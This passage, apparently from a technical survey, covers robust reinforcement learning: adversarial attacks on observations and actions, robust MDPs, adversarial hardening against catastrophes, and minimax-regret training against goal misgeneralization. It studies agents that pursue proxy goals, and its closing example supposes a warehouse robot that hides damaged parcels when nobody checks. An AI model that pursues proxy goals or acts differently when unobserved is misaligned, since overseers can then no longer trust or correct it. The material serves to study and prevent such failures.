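| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 0.7 |

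The times are for HalfCheetah only. Advis ran more copies of the environment in parallel than the other methods, and with a similar batch size it took 1.4 times as long as ordinary training.

Advis has the best worst case in every task but sacrifices ordinary return, where it ranks lowest on Hopper and second lowest on Walker. Its lead over Radial on HalfCheetah is small. The ranking changed with the cutoff on Walker, where the agent with the smoothness penalty overtakes Advis. That agent's score of 401 reflects a few very damaging attackers.

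The table is less fair to WocaR and the two alternating methods, because Andam and colleagues tested each idea separately, whereas earlier work had added the smoothness penalty to the other methods. Their paper *A Unified and Constrained View* gives a theoretical reason for combining the ideas. Its bounds on the value lost under attack consist of Radial's or WocaR's training term plus the smoothness penalty, so if training reduces only one part, the other can still grow. These bounds contain similarly large constants, so they are more useful for justifying the choice of training terms than for limiting the possible loss.

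### Learning to beat one attacker

An agent that trains against a learned attacker may learn to resist only that attacker. Liang and colleagues noticed that a PA-ATLA walker earned high rewards under attack by jumping on one leg, which they took as a possible sign of overfitting. Their own agent learned to lower its body, a more natural way to resist a disturbance.

The results of Andam and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their PA-ATLA agent was the walking robot in the previous section that withstood SA-RL attackers but not Robust SARSA. It had trained against a PA-AD attacker and still scored 3,737 against the strongest new PA-AD attacker. On HalfCheetah, the ATLA agent's return fell from 5,401 to 343 even against a newly trained attacker of the type it had trained with, much as the repaired versions of KataGo lost to new ring attacks.

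Methods that calculate a range of possible actions should be less prone to this failure because they don't depend on a particular attacker. They can still fail in other ways, as WocaR's results in the table show.

### Disturbed actions

An attacker who has reached a robot's motors can change its actions directly. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, study an attacker who adds a disturbance δ of at most ε to each component of the action. They evaluate a policy with an equation much like WocaR's:

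Q_adv(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E( min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) )

Here a′ is the action the policy intends to take next. The reachable actions are those within ε of a′, so the method needs no convex relaxation.

The theoretical results are also more favorable than those for false observations. Nie and colleagues proved that alternating between this evaluation and improving the policy never makes the worst case worse and converges to an optimal policy. The agent still sees the true state, so it can choose the best response for each state separately and doesn't face the trade-off in the three-state example. The proof assumes exact calculations, which neural networks only approximate.

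In practice, they train the policy on a mixture of the ordinary Q-function and Q_adv, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary one. When the two would change the policy in opposite directions, the method removes from each change the part that opposes the other. They applied this to TD3, a model-free method for continuous actions. The strongest attack in their tests picks the disturbance with the lowest Q_adv value at each step.

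| Task | Ordinary TD3 | Trained alongside an action attacker | Adversary-aware TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The middle column shows a 2019 approach that trains the agent and an attacker together. Its agents lost so much ordinary skill that two of them did worse under attack than unprotected agents. The adversary-aware agents improved both with and without attacks, although the gain under attack on HalfCheetah was only 10 percent. Nie and colleagues did not use large populations of learned attackers, as Andam and colleagues did, so the true worst-case performance may be lower.

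### Preparing for the wrong threat

All of these methods need a budget ε before training starts. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) explicitly assumes that the agent knows ε, or an upper bound on it, while it learns, although real attackers do not disclose their budgets.

Protection can fade quickly when the attacker's budget exceeds the one used in training. The Advis walker, trained for a budget of 0.05, scored 3,190 against Robust SARSA attackers with that budget, 1,936 when their budget was 0.075, and 910 when it was 0.1. Training for too large a budget reduces performance against weaker attacks. When Nie and colleagues tested agents against action disturbances of 0.2, those trained with budgets between 0.20 and 0.25 did best overall. Within that range, smaller budgets worked better against weak attackers and larger ones against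 strong attackers.

A larger ε doesn't help if the attacker changes the environment instead of the agent's observations. Wang and Liu studied an attacker who rearranges a simulated kitchen before an agent starts cooking, for example by leaving an onion on an empty counter. The agent then observes the kitchen accurately, but the layout is unfamiliar, and such changes greatly reduced the rewards of standard agents. Wang and Liu argue that methods designed for small observation errors may not suit this threat. Their method first trains the agent to behave much as it did in the original kitchen, then lets it learn from reward in the altered ones. The first stage deliberately doesn't require identical behaviour, because the agent might then learn to ignore real changes in its surroundings.

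## Training against a range of possible dynamics

A robot trained in a simulator learns how that simulator's floor, motors and shelves behave. If someone wets the real floor, the robot travels further after the same braking command. The usual way to prepare an agent for such changes is to train it for the worst case over a range of transition rules.

### The robust Markov decision process

A *robust Markov decision process* has a *nominal* transition rule P⁰, which describes the environment the agent trains in, and an *uncertainty set*, which contains every rule the designer wants the agent to withstand. The set usually consists of all rules within some distance, called the radius, of the nominal one. The agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over the rules in the set.

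Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that an assumption called *rectangularity* makes this problem efficient to solve. In its most common form, the adversary picks the transition probabilities for each state and action from a separate set U(s, a), and a choice in one place does not limit the choices elsewhere. The worst case then splits into one small problem per entry of the Q-table:

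Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of E_P( max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) )

Anyone who knows the nominal rule can solve this robust Bellman equation by repeated calculation, like the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues note that there is a deterministic policy that is best from every state, which was not true when the attacker could falsify observations. Without rectangularity, finding the best policy is NP-hard, as Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) point out in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

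The drawback of rectangularity is pessimism. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the first of two actions leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, while the second reverses these probabilities. If the same unknown p governs both actions, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin has a one-half chance of reaching the good state, whatever p is. A set that treats the actions separately lets the adversary use p = 0 for the first and p = 1 for the second, so both lead to the bad state. In the warehouse, such a set includes a floor that is slippery whenever the robot brakes and dry whenever sliding would help. A weaker assumption, *s-rectangularity*, treats only the states separately, so the designer can link the actions within a state and restore the coin toss's one-half chance of success.

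### A safe action and a risky one

A common measure of distance between transition rules is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

KL(P ‖ P⁰) = Σ P(s′) · ln( P(s′) / P⁰(s′) )

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as P gives more probability to outcomes that are unlikely under P⁰.

Suppose the robot can take a long route that pays 0.8 for certain, or a short cut that pays 1 with nominal probability 0.95 and otherwise 0. An ordinary agent takes the short cut, which is worth 0.95 on average. To lower the chance of success to 0.8, an adversary needs a radius of

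0.8 · ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.05) = −0.137 + 0.277 = 0.14

At this radius the two routes are equally good in the worst case, and beyond it the long route wins.

| Radius | Worst-case value of the short cut | Worst-case value of the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3.00 | 0 | 0.80 |

The long route keeps its value at every radius because it never fails under the nominal rule. Every Kullback–Leibler set excludes any P that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under P⁰, because the divergence is then infinite. The guarantee therefore does not cover an adversary who parks a trolley across the long route, where nothing has stood before.

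A set based on total variation distance can include new outcomes. With radius σ, the adversary can move a share σ of the probability to any state. If both routes can end in a failure worth 0, the worst case is 0.95 − σ for the short cut and 0.8 · (1 − σ) for the long route. At σ = 0.15 these are 0.80 and 0.68, and the long route has the better worst case only when σ exceeds 0.75. The total variation set of radius 0.15 and the Kullback–Leibler set of radius 0.14 both let the short cut's failure rate rise from 5 to 20 percent. If both radii are slightly larger, the long route has the better worst case under the Kullback–Leibler set, but the short cut still does under the total variation set.

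### Estimating a worst case from ordinary samples

A model-free learner experiences only the nominal rule. It can still estimate the worst case because of a duality result from optimization theory, which holds for any radius δ above zero:

min over P with KL(P ‖ P⁰) ≤ δ of E_P(V) = max over β ≥ 0 of { −β · ln E_P⁰( e^(−V/β) ) − βδ }

The left side is an average under a rule the agent never encounters, but to compute the right side, the agent only has to estimate an average under the nominal rule from samples and search for the best value of one number, β.

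For the short cut with δ = 0.14, the best β is about 0.64. Each success then contributes e^(−1/0.64) = 0.21 and each failure contributes 1, so the average is 0.95 × 0.21 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25. The formula gives −0.64 × ln 0.25 − 0.64 × 0.14 = 0.80, as before. Failures make up 5 percent of the samples but a fifth of this average, which is also their worst-case probability.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, turned this formula into a learning algorithm. It needs a simulator that will return a next state for any state and action on request. With fixed rewards, it works as follows:

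1. Set every entry Q(s, a) to 0.
2. In round k, draw n next states s′₁, …, s′ₙ from the simulator for each state s and action a. Look up the value of each, V(s′ᵢ) = max over a′ of Q(s′ᵢ, a′), in the table from the previous round.
3. Compute the target T(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max over β ≥ 0 of { −β · ln( (1/n) Σ e^(−V(s′ᵢ)/β) ) − βδ }.
4. Update Q(s, a) ← (1 − λₖ) · Q(s, a) + λₖ · T(s, a), with λₖ = 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k), and discard the samples.
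5. After the last round, choose the action with the highest Q in each state.

The algorithm is model-free because it stores only the Q-table and one small batch of samples. The full version also lets the adversary disturb random rewards, using the same formula.

With a batch size n of one, the best β is zero and the target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning, so the robustness disappears. Ten samples of the short cut have a 60 percent chance of containing no failure, in which case the target is computed as if success were certain. On average, small batches therefore make the worst case look better than it is. Wang, Si and colleagues bound this bias and choose a batch size large enough to control it.

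The proof by Wang, Si and colleagues covers only radii below p/24, where p is the smallest nonzero probability in the nominal rule. For the short cut this limit is about 0.002, which lets the adversary raise the failure rate from 5 to about 6.5 percent. The long route becomes the better choice only at a radius 67 times larger. Wang, Si and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that large radii can produce overly conservative policies. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) counters that designers often need a large radius, particularly when the simulator is a rough model of reality. Its method also needs a simulator but does not have this limit.

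A real robot cannot jump to any state on request. For total variation sets, Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method that learns from one continuous run. The worst rule in such a set moves a share σ of the probability from the best next states to the worst one. Their algorithm imitates this by redirecting some of the best next states it observes to a fixed state before an otherwise ordinary Q-learning update. It chooses which states to redirect using value estimates from an earlier stage of training. With σ = 0.15, it would count about 15 of every 95 successes on the short cut as failures.

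### How many samples robustness takes

Sample-complexity bounds give the number of samples that is enough to come within ε of the best worst-case value, with high probability. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian et al., November 2026) gives the tightest bound so far for Kullback–Leibler sets. The table compares it with other bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

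| Uncertainty set | Type of algorithm | Data | Samples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Model-based | Simulator | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) | Chen and colleagues |
| Total variation | Model-based | Simulator | SA / ((1−γ)² · max(1−γ, σ) · ε²) | Chen and colleagues |
| Total variation | Model-free | Simulator | SA / ((1−γ)³ · max(1−γ, σ) · ε²) | Jiao and Li |
| Total variation | Model-free | One run | 1 / (μ(1−γ)³ · max(1−γ, σ) · ε²) + t / (μ(1−γ)) | Jiao and Li |
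| Kullback–Leibler, δ < p/24 | Model-free | Simulator | SA / (p³(1−γ)⁴ε²) | Wang, Si and colleagues |
| Kullback–Leibler, δ ≤ 1 | Model-based | Simulator | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) · (1 + min(e^(δ/p), √δ/p, 1/p) + √δ/(1−γ)) | Wang, Bastian and colleagues |

In the bound for one run, μ is the share of time the run spends on its least frequent combination of state and action, and t measures how long the starting point continues to affect the run. If the robot tries some action in some aisle only once in a million steps, the bound contains a factor of a million.

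With a total variation set, learning a robust policy can take fewer samples than learning an ordinary one. For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the model-based bound on the number of samples is a tenth of the ordinary bound. The adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability 0.1 at every step, so any state's advantage is short-lived. The values of any two states therefore differ by at most about 9, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem, and a smaller range is easier to estimate. Chen and colleagues report that sets based on the χ² divergence never reduce the number of samples below that of the ordinary problem.

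With γ = 0.99, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.14, the new bound for Kullback–Leibler sets is roughly 50 times the ordinary one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the best earlier bound, which is about 2,000 times the ordinary one. Wang, Bastian and colleagues also proved that in the hardest problems every algorithm needs at least about 16 times as many samples, so there is little room to improve the new bound. When the radius is below both p and (1 − γ)², robustness requires no extra samples.

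Model-free learners have much weaker guarantees. For the same γ and p, the bound from Wang, Si and colleagues is 800,000 times the ordinary one, and it does not cover a radius of 0.14. Both bounds are upper limits on the samples needed, so part of the difference may come from loose proofs. Wang, Bastian and colleagues expect that their analysis could improve the model-free bounds too.

These results all apply to finite tables. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² is enough for continuous states, but only for uncertainty sets with a particular structure. Neither this bound nor the earlier ones cover large neural networks.

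### Adding a safety constraint

A designer may also want the agent to stay safe under every rule in the set. Ganguly and Ghosh study agents that maximize worst-case reward while keeping the worst-case expected total of a second score above a threshold. The second score could, for example, count the steps the robot spends at a safe distance from people.

An agent that must meet a threshold over an episode needs memory. Near the end, a robot that has already met the threshold can take a profitable risk, while a robot in the same place that has not met it must be careful. Ganguly and Ghosh proved that policies using only the current state can be strictly worse than policies with memory, even with rectangular uncertainty sets, so they add the amount still required to the state. The constraint can also give an advantage to an adversary that adapts the dynamics at every step. Without the constraint,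 an adversary that fixes the dynamics before the episode can do as much damage to the best policy. Ganguly and Ghosh therefore plan for the adaptive adversary.

Their method is model-based because it estimates the nominal rule from a simulator. It then works backwards from the last step, choosing at each point the mixture of at most two actions that gives the most reward while meeting the constraint. For total variation sets and episodes of H steps, about SAH⁵/ε² samples are enough. For Kullback–Leibler sets, the bound is larger by a factor of 1/(δ²p²), which is about 20,000 when δ is 0.14 and p is 0.05. The resulting policy misses the threshold by at most ε, and its reward is at most ε below that of any policy that meets the threshold on every possible path.

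The reward guarantee assumes that a policy of the second kind exists. A total variation set lets the adversary send the robot to any state, including states from which the robot cannot reach the threshold. If there are such states, the assumption fails and the guarantee does not apply.

Because the constraint applies to an expected total, individual episodes can still fall short. Ganguly and Ghosh describe a stricter version for designers who know which transitions are possible. It allows an action only if the agent can still meet the threshold afterward, whichever possible transitions occur, so the agent meets it in every episode. The stricter version can earn less reward. In one example it earns nothing, while the ordinary version earns 0.5. A list of possible transitions compiled from samples may also miss a rare one.

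### Choosing the set

A radius is easier to judge as a change in the probability of particular outcomes. A Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.14 lets an adversary raise the chance of failure from 5 to 20 percent, or the chance of a shelf collapse from 0.1 to 4.8 percent. But if the designer estimates the nominal rule from recorded lifts and none of them ended in a collapse, the estimated probability of a collapse is zero, and the adversary cannot raise it at any radius. A designer who knows that shelves can collapse should therefore give a collapse a small probability in the simulator, even if none has been recorded.

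An agent trained on too small a set keeps taking the short cut when conditions make it a bad choice, while one trained on too large a set gives up reward to guard against dynamics it will never meet. Wang, Bastian and colleagues show that once the radius reaches ln(1/p), the agent assumes that every action leads to its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. For the short cut this happens at a radius of 3, where the robot would prefer a guaranteed reward of 0.01 to taking it. If every available action could end in disaster, they all look equally bad and the agent has no reason to prefer the less risky ones. Minimax regret, an alternative objective that compares the agent with the best policy for each environment, can avoid some of this pessimism.

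Large sets also make training harder. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) found that a simulated hopping robot coped badly with disturbances when it trained with a small radius and became overly cautious with a large one. Their method starts with a small radius and enlarges it as the agent improves. It sets the pace using β from the duality formula, which is the rate at which the agent's worst-case value falls as the radius grows. For the short cut at a radius of 0.14, β is 0.64, so increasing the radius by 0.01 lowers the worst-case value by about 0.0064. When β is high, the radius grows more slowly or shrinks.

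Across several simulated control tasks, this raised the average return under disturbances by 24.1 percent compared with ordinary training and with fixed or hand-designed schedules. The designer still has to choose the target radius, and the agent may not reach it. The update rule pulls the radius towards the target and pushes it back in proportion to β, so the radius settles below the target as long as extra robustness still lowers the agent's return.

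## Training on environments chosen to expose the agent

An adversary may choose not only the dynamics but everything else about the environment, such as where the shelves stand, what lies on the floor and where the robot starts. Christiano's 2016 model of catastrophes included a training procedure meant to cover any environment. It "hardens" the agent by repeating two steps before each real episode:

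1. Search over all possible environments, running the agent on each one to obtain a transcript.
2. If the oracle judges a transcript catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.

The real episode begins once the search finds no catastrophe. Each pass through step 2 gives the agent an example of a mistake it still makes. A competent learner needs a limited number of examples to find the best policy that avoids catastrophe. The procedure adds at most that many transcripts, plus one for each episode.

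The search in step 1 takes exponential time. If each of 40 floor squares may or may not hold a crate, there are about a trillion layouts, and each additional square doubles the number. Moving people add even more possibilities. If a worker can move in five ways at each step, a 100-step episode can unfold in about 10⁷⁰ ways.

Christiano therefore suggested replacing the search with a game against a second learner, B, which plays the part of the environment. The agent and B take turns to move, and B wins if the transcript is catastrophic. When B wins, the designer adds the transcript to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1. When B loses, it gets −1. The real episode starts once B has lost N games in a row.

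The hope is that if B cannot cause a catastrophe, the real environment cannot either. A run of losses by B is weak evidence for this, because B may win only rarely or may never discover a whole type of attack, as happened when new attackers beat the repaired versions of KataGo. Christiano thought the game had serious problems and would not work alone, but could be combined with other techniques.

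### An agent that learns the wrong goal

Many designers have a reward function but no catastrophe oracle, so they must choose the adversary's objective. This choice matters most for malign failures, in which the agent is competent but pursues the wrong goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner earn almost the same reward in training. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner will run there skilfully even when the cheese is somewhere else. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a *proxy goal* that coincided with the intended goal in training.

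Further training in maze navigation would only make this mouse reach the wrong place faster. It needs to train on levels where the proxy goal and the true goal conflict. A level is *revealing* if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal earns clearly less than the best possible return under the true goal. On an ordinary level, every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the true goal, so training there never discourages the mouse from pursuing the proxy.

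### Average return, worst-case return and regret

The regret of a policy π on a level θ is its shortfall from the best policy for that level:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V is the expected return. A *minimax regret* policy minimizes its maximum regret over all levels. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 98 percent of training levels, elsewhere in 1 percent, and behind solid walls in the remaining 1 percent. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and we ignore discounting.

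| Policy | Average return in training | Worst-case return | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Training never finds the exact optimum, so we assume it stops at some policy within ε = 0.01 of the best. If the designer maximizes average return, the corner-seeking mouse meets this condition. If the cheese is always away from the corner after deployment, this mouse earns nothing, while the best policy earns 1.

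Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes the example. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, let α be the share of revealing levels in training and β their share in deployment, and let C be the loss that a proxy-seeking policy can incur on each revealing level. If α ≤ ε, then some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training, yet pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

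Theorem 2 gives the corresponding guarantee for regret. If a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible on every distribution of levels in the level space. This follows because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly on each one, so the lowest achievable maximum is zero and the policy's regret is at most ε on any level. Its average regret over the deployment levels therefore cannot exceed ε. The bound does not depend on the share of revealing levels in training. If the adversary finds only levels within η of the maximum regret, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

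Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best on every possible distribution must be a minimax regret policy to within ε. In the example, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is reachable but not in the corner, and an adversary seeking high regret would keep choosing such levels until the mouse changed its goal.

Maximizing worst-case return doesn't work here, because no policy can reach cheese behind solid walls. All three policies have a worst-case return of zero, so the objective can't rank them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice against adversaries that picked the levels with the lowest return, unsolvable levels made up about 80 percent of the adversaries' collections for most training mixtures, compared with 18 percent of the levels from the ordinary generator. The mice learned too little to do well even when the cheese was in the corner. Regret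 is zero on an unsolvable level, so an adversary that maximizes regret isn't rewarded for choosing one.

### Low regret and catastrophe

Regret compares expected returns, so it can hide a rare disaster. It also does not measure harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a shortfall from the best policy can be merely disappointing. Suppose a warehouse is worth 60 without a robot. In one layout, the best robot would raise this to 150 and the actual robot raises it to 70, so its regret is 80. In another, the best robot would raise the value only to 65 and the actual robot destroys the stock, reducing the value to 0, so its regret is 65. An adversary that maximizes regret would choose the first layout, although the robot does harm only in the second.

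Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. The *baseline value* is the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it counts as harm. The *orthogonal value* is the value of events unrelated to what people want, such as shelves and parcels in an arbitrary arrangement. Harm is more catastrophic the closer performance falls to the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. An adversary seeking the largest drop below the baseline would choose the second layout.

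### Finding levels with high regret

*Unsupervised environment design* trains an agent on levels that an adversary selects or builds during training, usually for high regret. Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for each level, which the designer does not have. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced the approach with a method called PAIRED, which substitutes a second agent, the antagonist, for the best policy. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the first agent's, and rewards a level generator for making the difference large. The generator gets no reward for an impossible level, since both agents fail. As the first agent masters easy levels, the generator has to build harder ones.

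Generators are difficult to train because they usually place every wall and object before receiving a single score. *Prioritized level replay*, as *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes it, builds no levels of its own. It draws random ones, keeps those with the highest scores in a buffer, and trains on a mixture of old and new. A robust version trains only on levels from the buffer and uses new ones just to estimate regret, which gives it a guarantee at equilibrium. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) writes the probability of replaying level i as

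P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_age(i)

The first part favours levels with high estimated regret, and the second favours levels whose estimates are old, because the agent has changed since they were made. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 and kept 4,096 levels. They also used ACCEL, which randomly edits replayed levels, such as by adding a wall, and keeps the edited copies with high regret.

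Replay methods often estimate an agent's regret on a level as its best return so far minus its current return. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, explain why this misses the hardest levels. In their example, a few random mazes have a locked door across the only route, so the agent must first fetch a key. If the agent has never solved such a maze, its best return is zero and so is the estimated regret, just as for an impossible maze. Another common estimate counts only the moments when the agent does better than it expected, which favours levels that turn out easier than they looked.

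Mead and colleagues instead look for the most promising point the agent reached. In an environment without randomness, if V(s) is the true value of the agent's policy from state s, then

regret ≥ max over t of ( r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ) ) − V(s₀)

Suppose the agent's estimated return is 0.3 at the start of a level and rises to 0.8 after it happens to take a certain turn. Ignoring discounting, a policy that always took this turn would earn at least 0.8, so the regret is at least 0.5, even if the agent never reached the goal on that attempt. The new estimate improved every method it was tested with. The best results came from combining it with a generator that builds each part of a level only when the agent is about to see it, and the advantage grew with the size of the environment. Because a learned value can be too high, which would make impossible levels look promising, the method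 gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. The agent therefore still has to solve a hard level once by luck before training on it.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, instead of estimating regret. This selects levels the agent solves about half the time, which is good for teaching skills but seems less suited to correcting a wrong goal. If the corner-seeking mouse happens to reach cheese away from the corner in 1 percent of attempts, the level's learnability is 0.0099, against a maximum of 0.25, while its regret is about 0.99.

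### Experiments with the mouse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods on three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes. They trained agents with proximal policy optimization for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the third task, and varied the share of revealing levels in the training mixture from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They tested each agent on 256 levels, almost all of them revealing. The comparison method, *domain randomization*, trains on levels drawn at random from the fixed training mixture and so maximizes average return.

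| Task | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Revealing levels | Share of revealing levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

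When training included fewer revealing levels, the randomized agents still did well on ordinary levels. On revealing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use, so their low scores there came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from incompetence.

In the corner task, every method based on regret learned the right goal when 1 percent of levels were revealing. The most robust combination was ACCEL with the exact best possible return, which the researchers computed by solving each maze. It generalized well in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. Designers seldom know the best possible return, and using the best return achieved so far instead made the methods less robust.

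Longer training was a poor substitute for an adversary. In the dish task with 0.1 percent revealing levels, domain randomization gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps. When revealing levels were rarer, it still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. Those methods took about twice as long per training run in the two cheese tasks, because they also have to play through levels just to score them.

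The percentages in the table depend on how conspicuous the proxy is. The researchers repeated the dish's position in six of the nine layers of the agent's observation to encourage the mistake. When the dish had only one layer, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. A designer therefore can't assume that 1 or 10 percent is safe for another task.

### Where misgeneralization persisted

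Each practical method failed when the share of revealing levels in the mixture fell below some threshold. Replay can only repeat levels that have already appeared, and the main experiments limited ACCEL to edits that could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one, so neither could find revealing levels if the mixture had none. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL filled its buffer with revealing levels even when the mixture contained none.

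In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with the estimated best return did worse than domain randomization. An agent is unlikely to open several scarce chests by chance, so its best return stays low and the levels that would expose it appear to have little regret. ACCEL's extra freedom seems to have worsened the result by letting it produce more of the levels that the estimate wrongly favoured. Some trained mice also failed to reach the cheese when it was on particular squares, although they succeeded on most others, and an adversary could put the cheese on those squares every time.

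Late corrections may also leave an old goal partly in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a separate goal for each. They then offered the agents 276 pairs of objects. In 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations that training had not covered.

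The agent still placed some value on features of the first goal after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent also valued the new feature less than it otherwise would have. Any procedure that trains an agent first and hardens it afterwards could have the same problem. This evidence is limited, though, because the second stage in these comparisons never offered the old goal as an alternative to the new one. Revealing levels offer both, so they give the agent a direct reason to abandon the old goal.

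### When the adversary gets stuck

Theorem 2 assumes that the agent can see the whole level. If two levels look identical but need different actions, no policy can do well on both, so some regret cannot be removed. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that this can stop training too early. In its example, some levels are T-shaped mazes with a hidden goal at one end. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the other. Because it cannot see the goal, it can only guess, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1. The other levels are ordinary mazes worth at most 0.9, where even an agent that never moves has a regret of no more than 0.9.

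An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore always choose T-mazes, so the agent never practises on ordinary mazes, even though it has nothing left to learn from T-mazes. Any policy that tosses a coin in the T-mazes is a minimax regret policy, including one that fails every ordinary maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended their guarantee to agents that see only part of their environment by adding a term to ε. This term is the lowest maximum regret that any policy can achieve, minus the lowest regret achievable on the deployment levels. For ordinary mazes it is 1 − 0 = 1, which is more than the whole reward.

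The remedy of Beukman and colleagues, called ReMiDi, applies minimax regret repeatedly:

1. Train the agent against an adversary that maximizes regret until neither can improve.
2. Fix what the agent does after every sequence of observations and actions that could occur on the levels this adversary chose.
3. Train a new adversary on the remaining levels, letting the agent change its behaviour only where step 2 did not fix it.
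4. Repeat until the adversaries have covered every level.

They proved that the final policy is still a minimax regret policy and that no round increases the greatest regret on the levels not yet covered. In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. Sometimes it could see which lever was correct, and sometimes it had to guess for ten times the stakes. Guessing has a regret of about 19.7, while a mistake when the answer is visible has a regret of at most 2. Robust level replay, even with exact regret, trained almost entirely on guessing and performed poorly when the answer was visible. ReMiDi guessed just as well and always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible.

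The researchers also trained simulated robots on a mixture of walking levels and levels where the robot had to take an arbitrary action it could not know. The table gives the robots' average returns for ordinary walking after this training.

| Method | Four-legged robot | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust level replay | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Adversary that minimizes return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
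| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain regret that no policy could remove, and they note that such regret has not been a serious problem in many earlier benchmarks. It may become more common as environments grow more complex and regret estimates improve. ReMiDi also requires information about which observation sequences can occur on which levels. The researchers could compute this exactly for their small tests, but the designer of a real robot would have to estimate it. The proofs assume that each round reaches an equilibrium, but the researchers trained for a fixed time and used only a few rounds.

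### What the designer has to provide

The guarantees apply only to levels the designer can generate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that anyone knows the proxy goal or the levels that reveal it beforehand, but the simulator must be able to produce those levels. To expose the warehouse robot that hides damaged parcels on days when nobody checks the back room, the simulator must include a back room, parcels that can break, and days without checks. If the simulated inspectors come every day, no level reveals the robot's goal, and the guarantee does not extend to a real warehouse where inspectors sometimes stay away.

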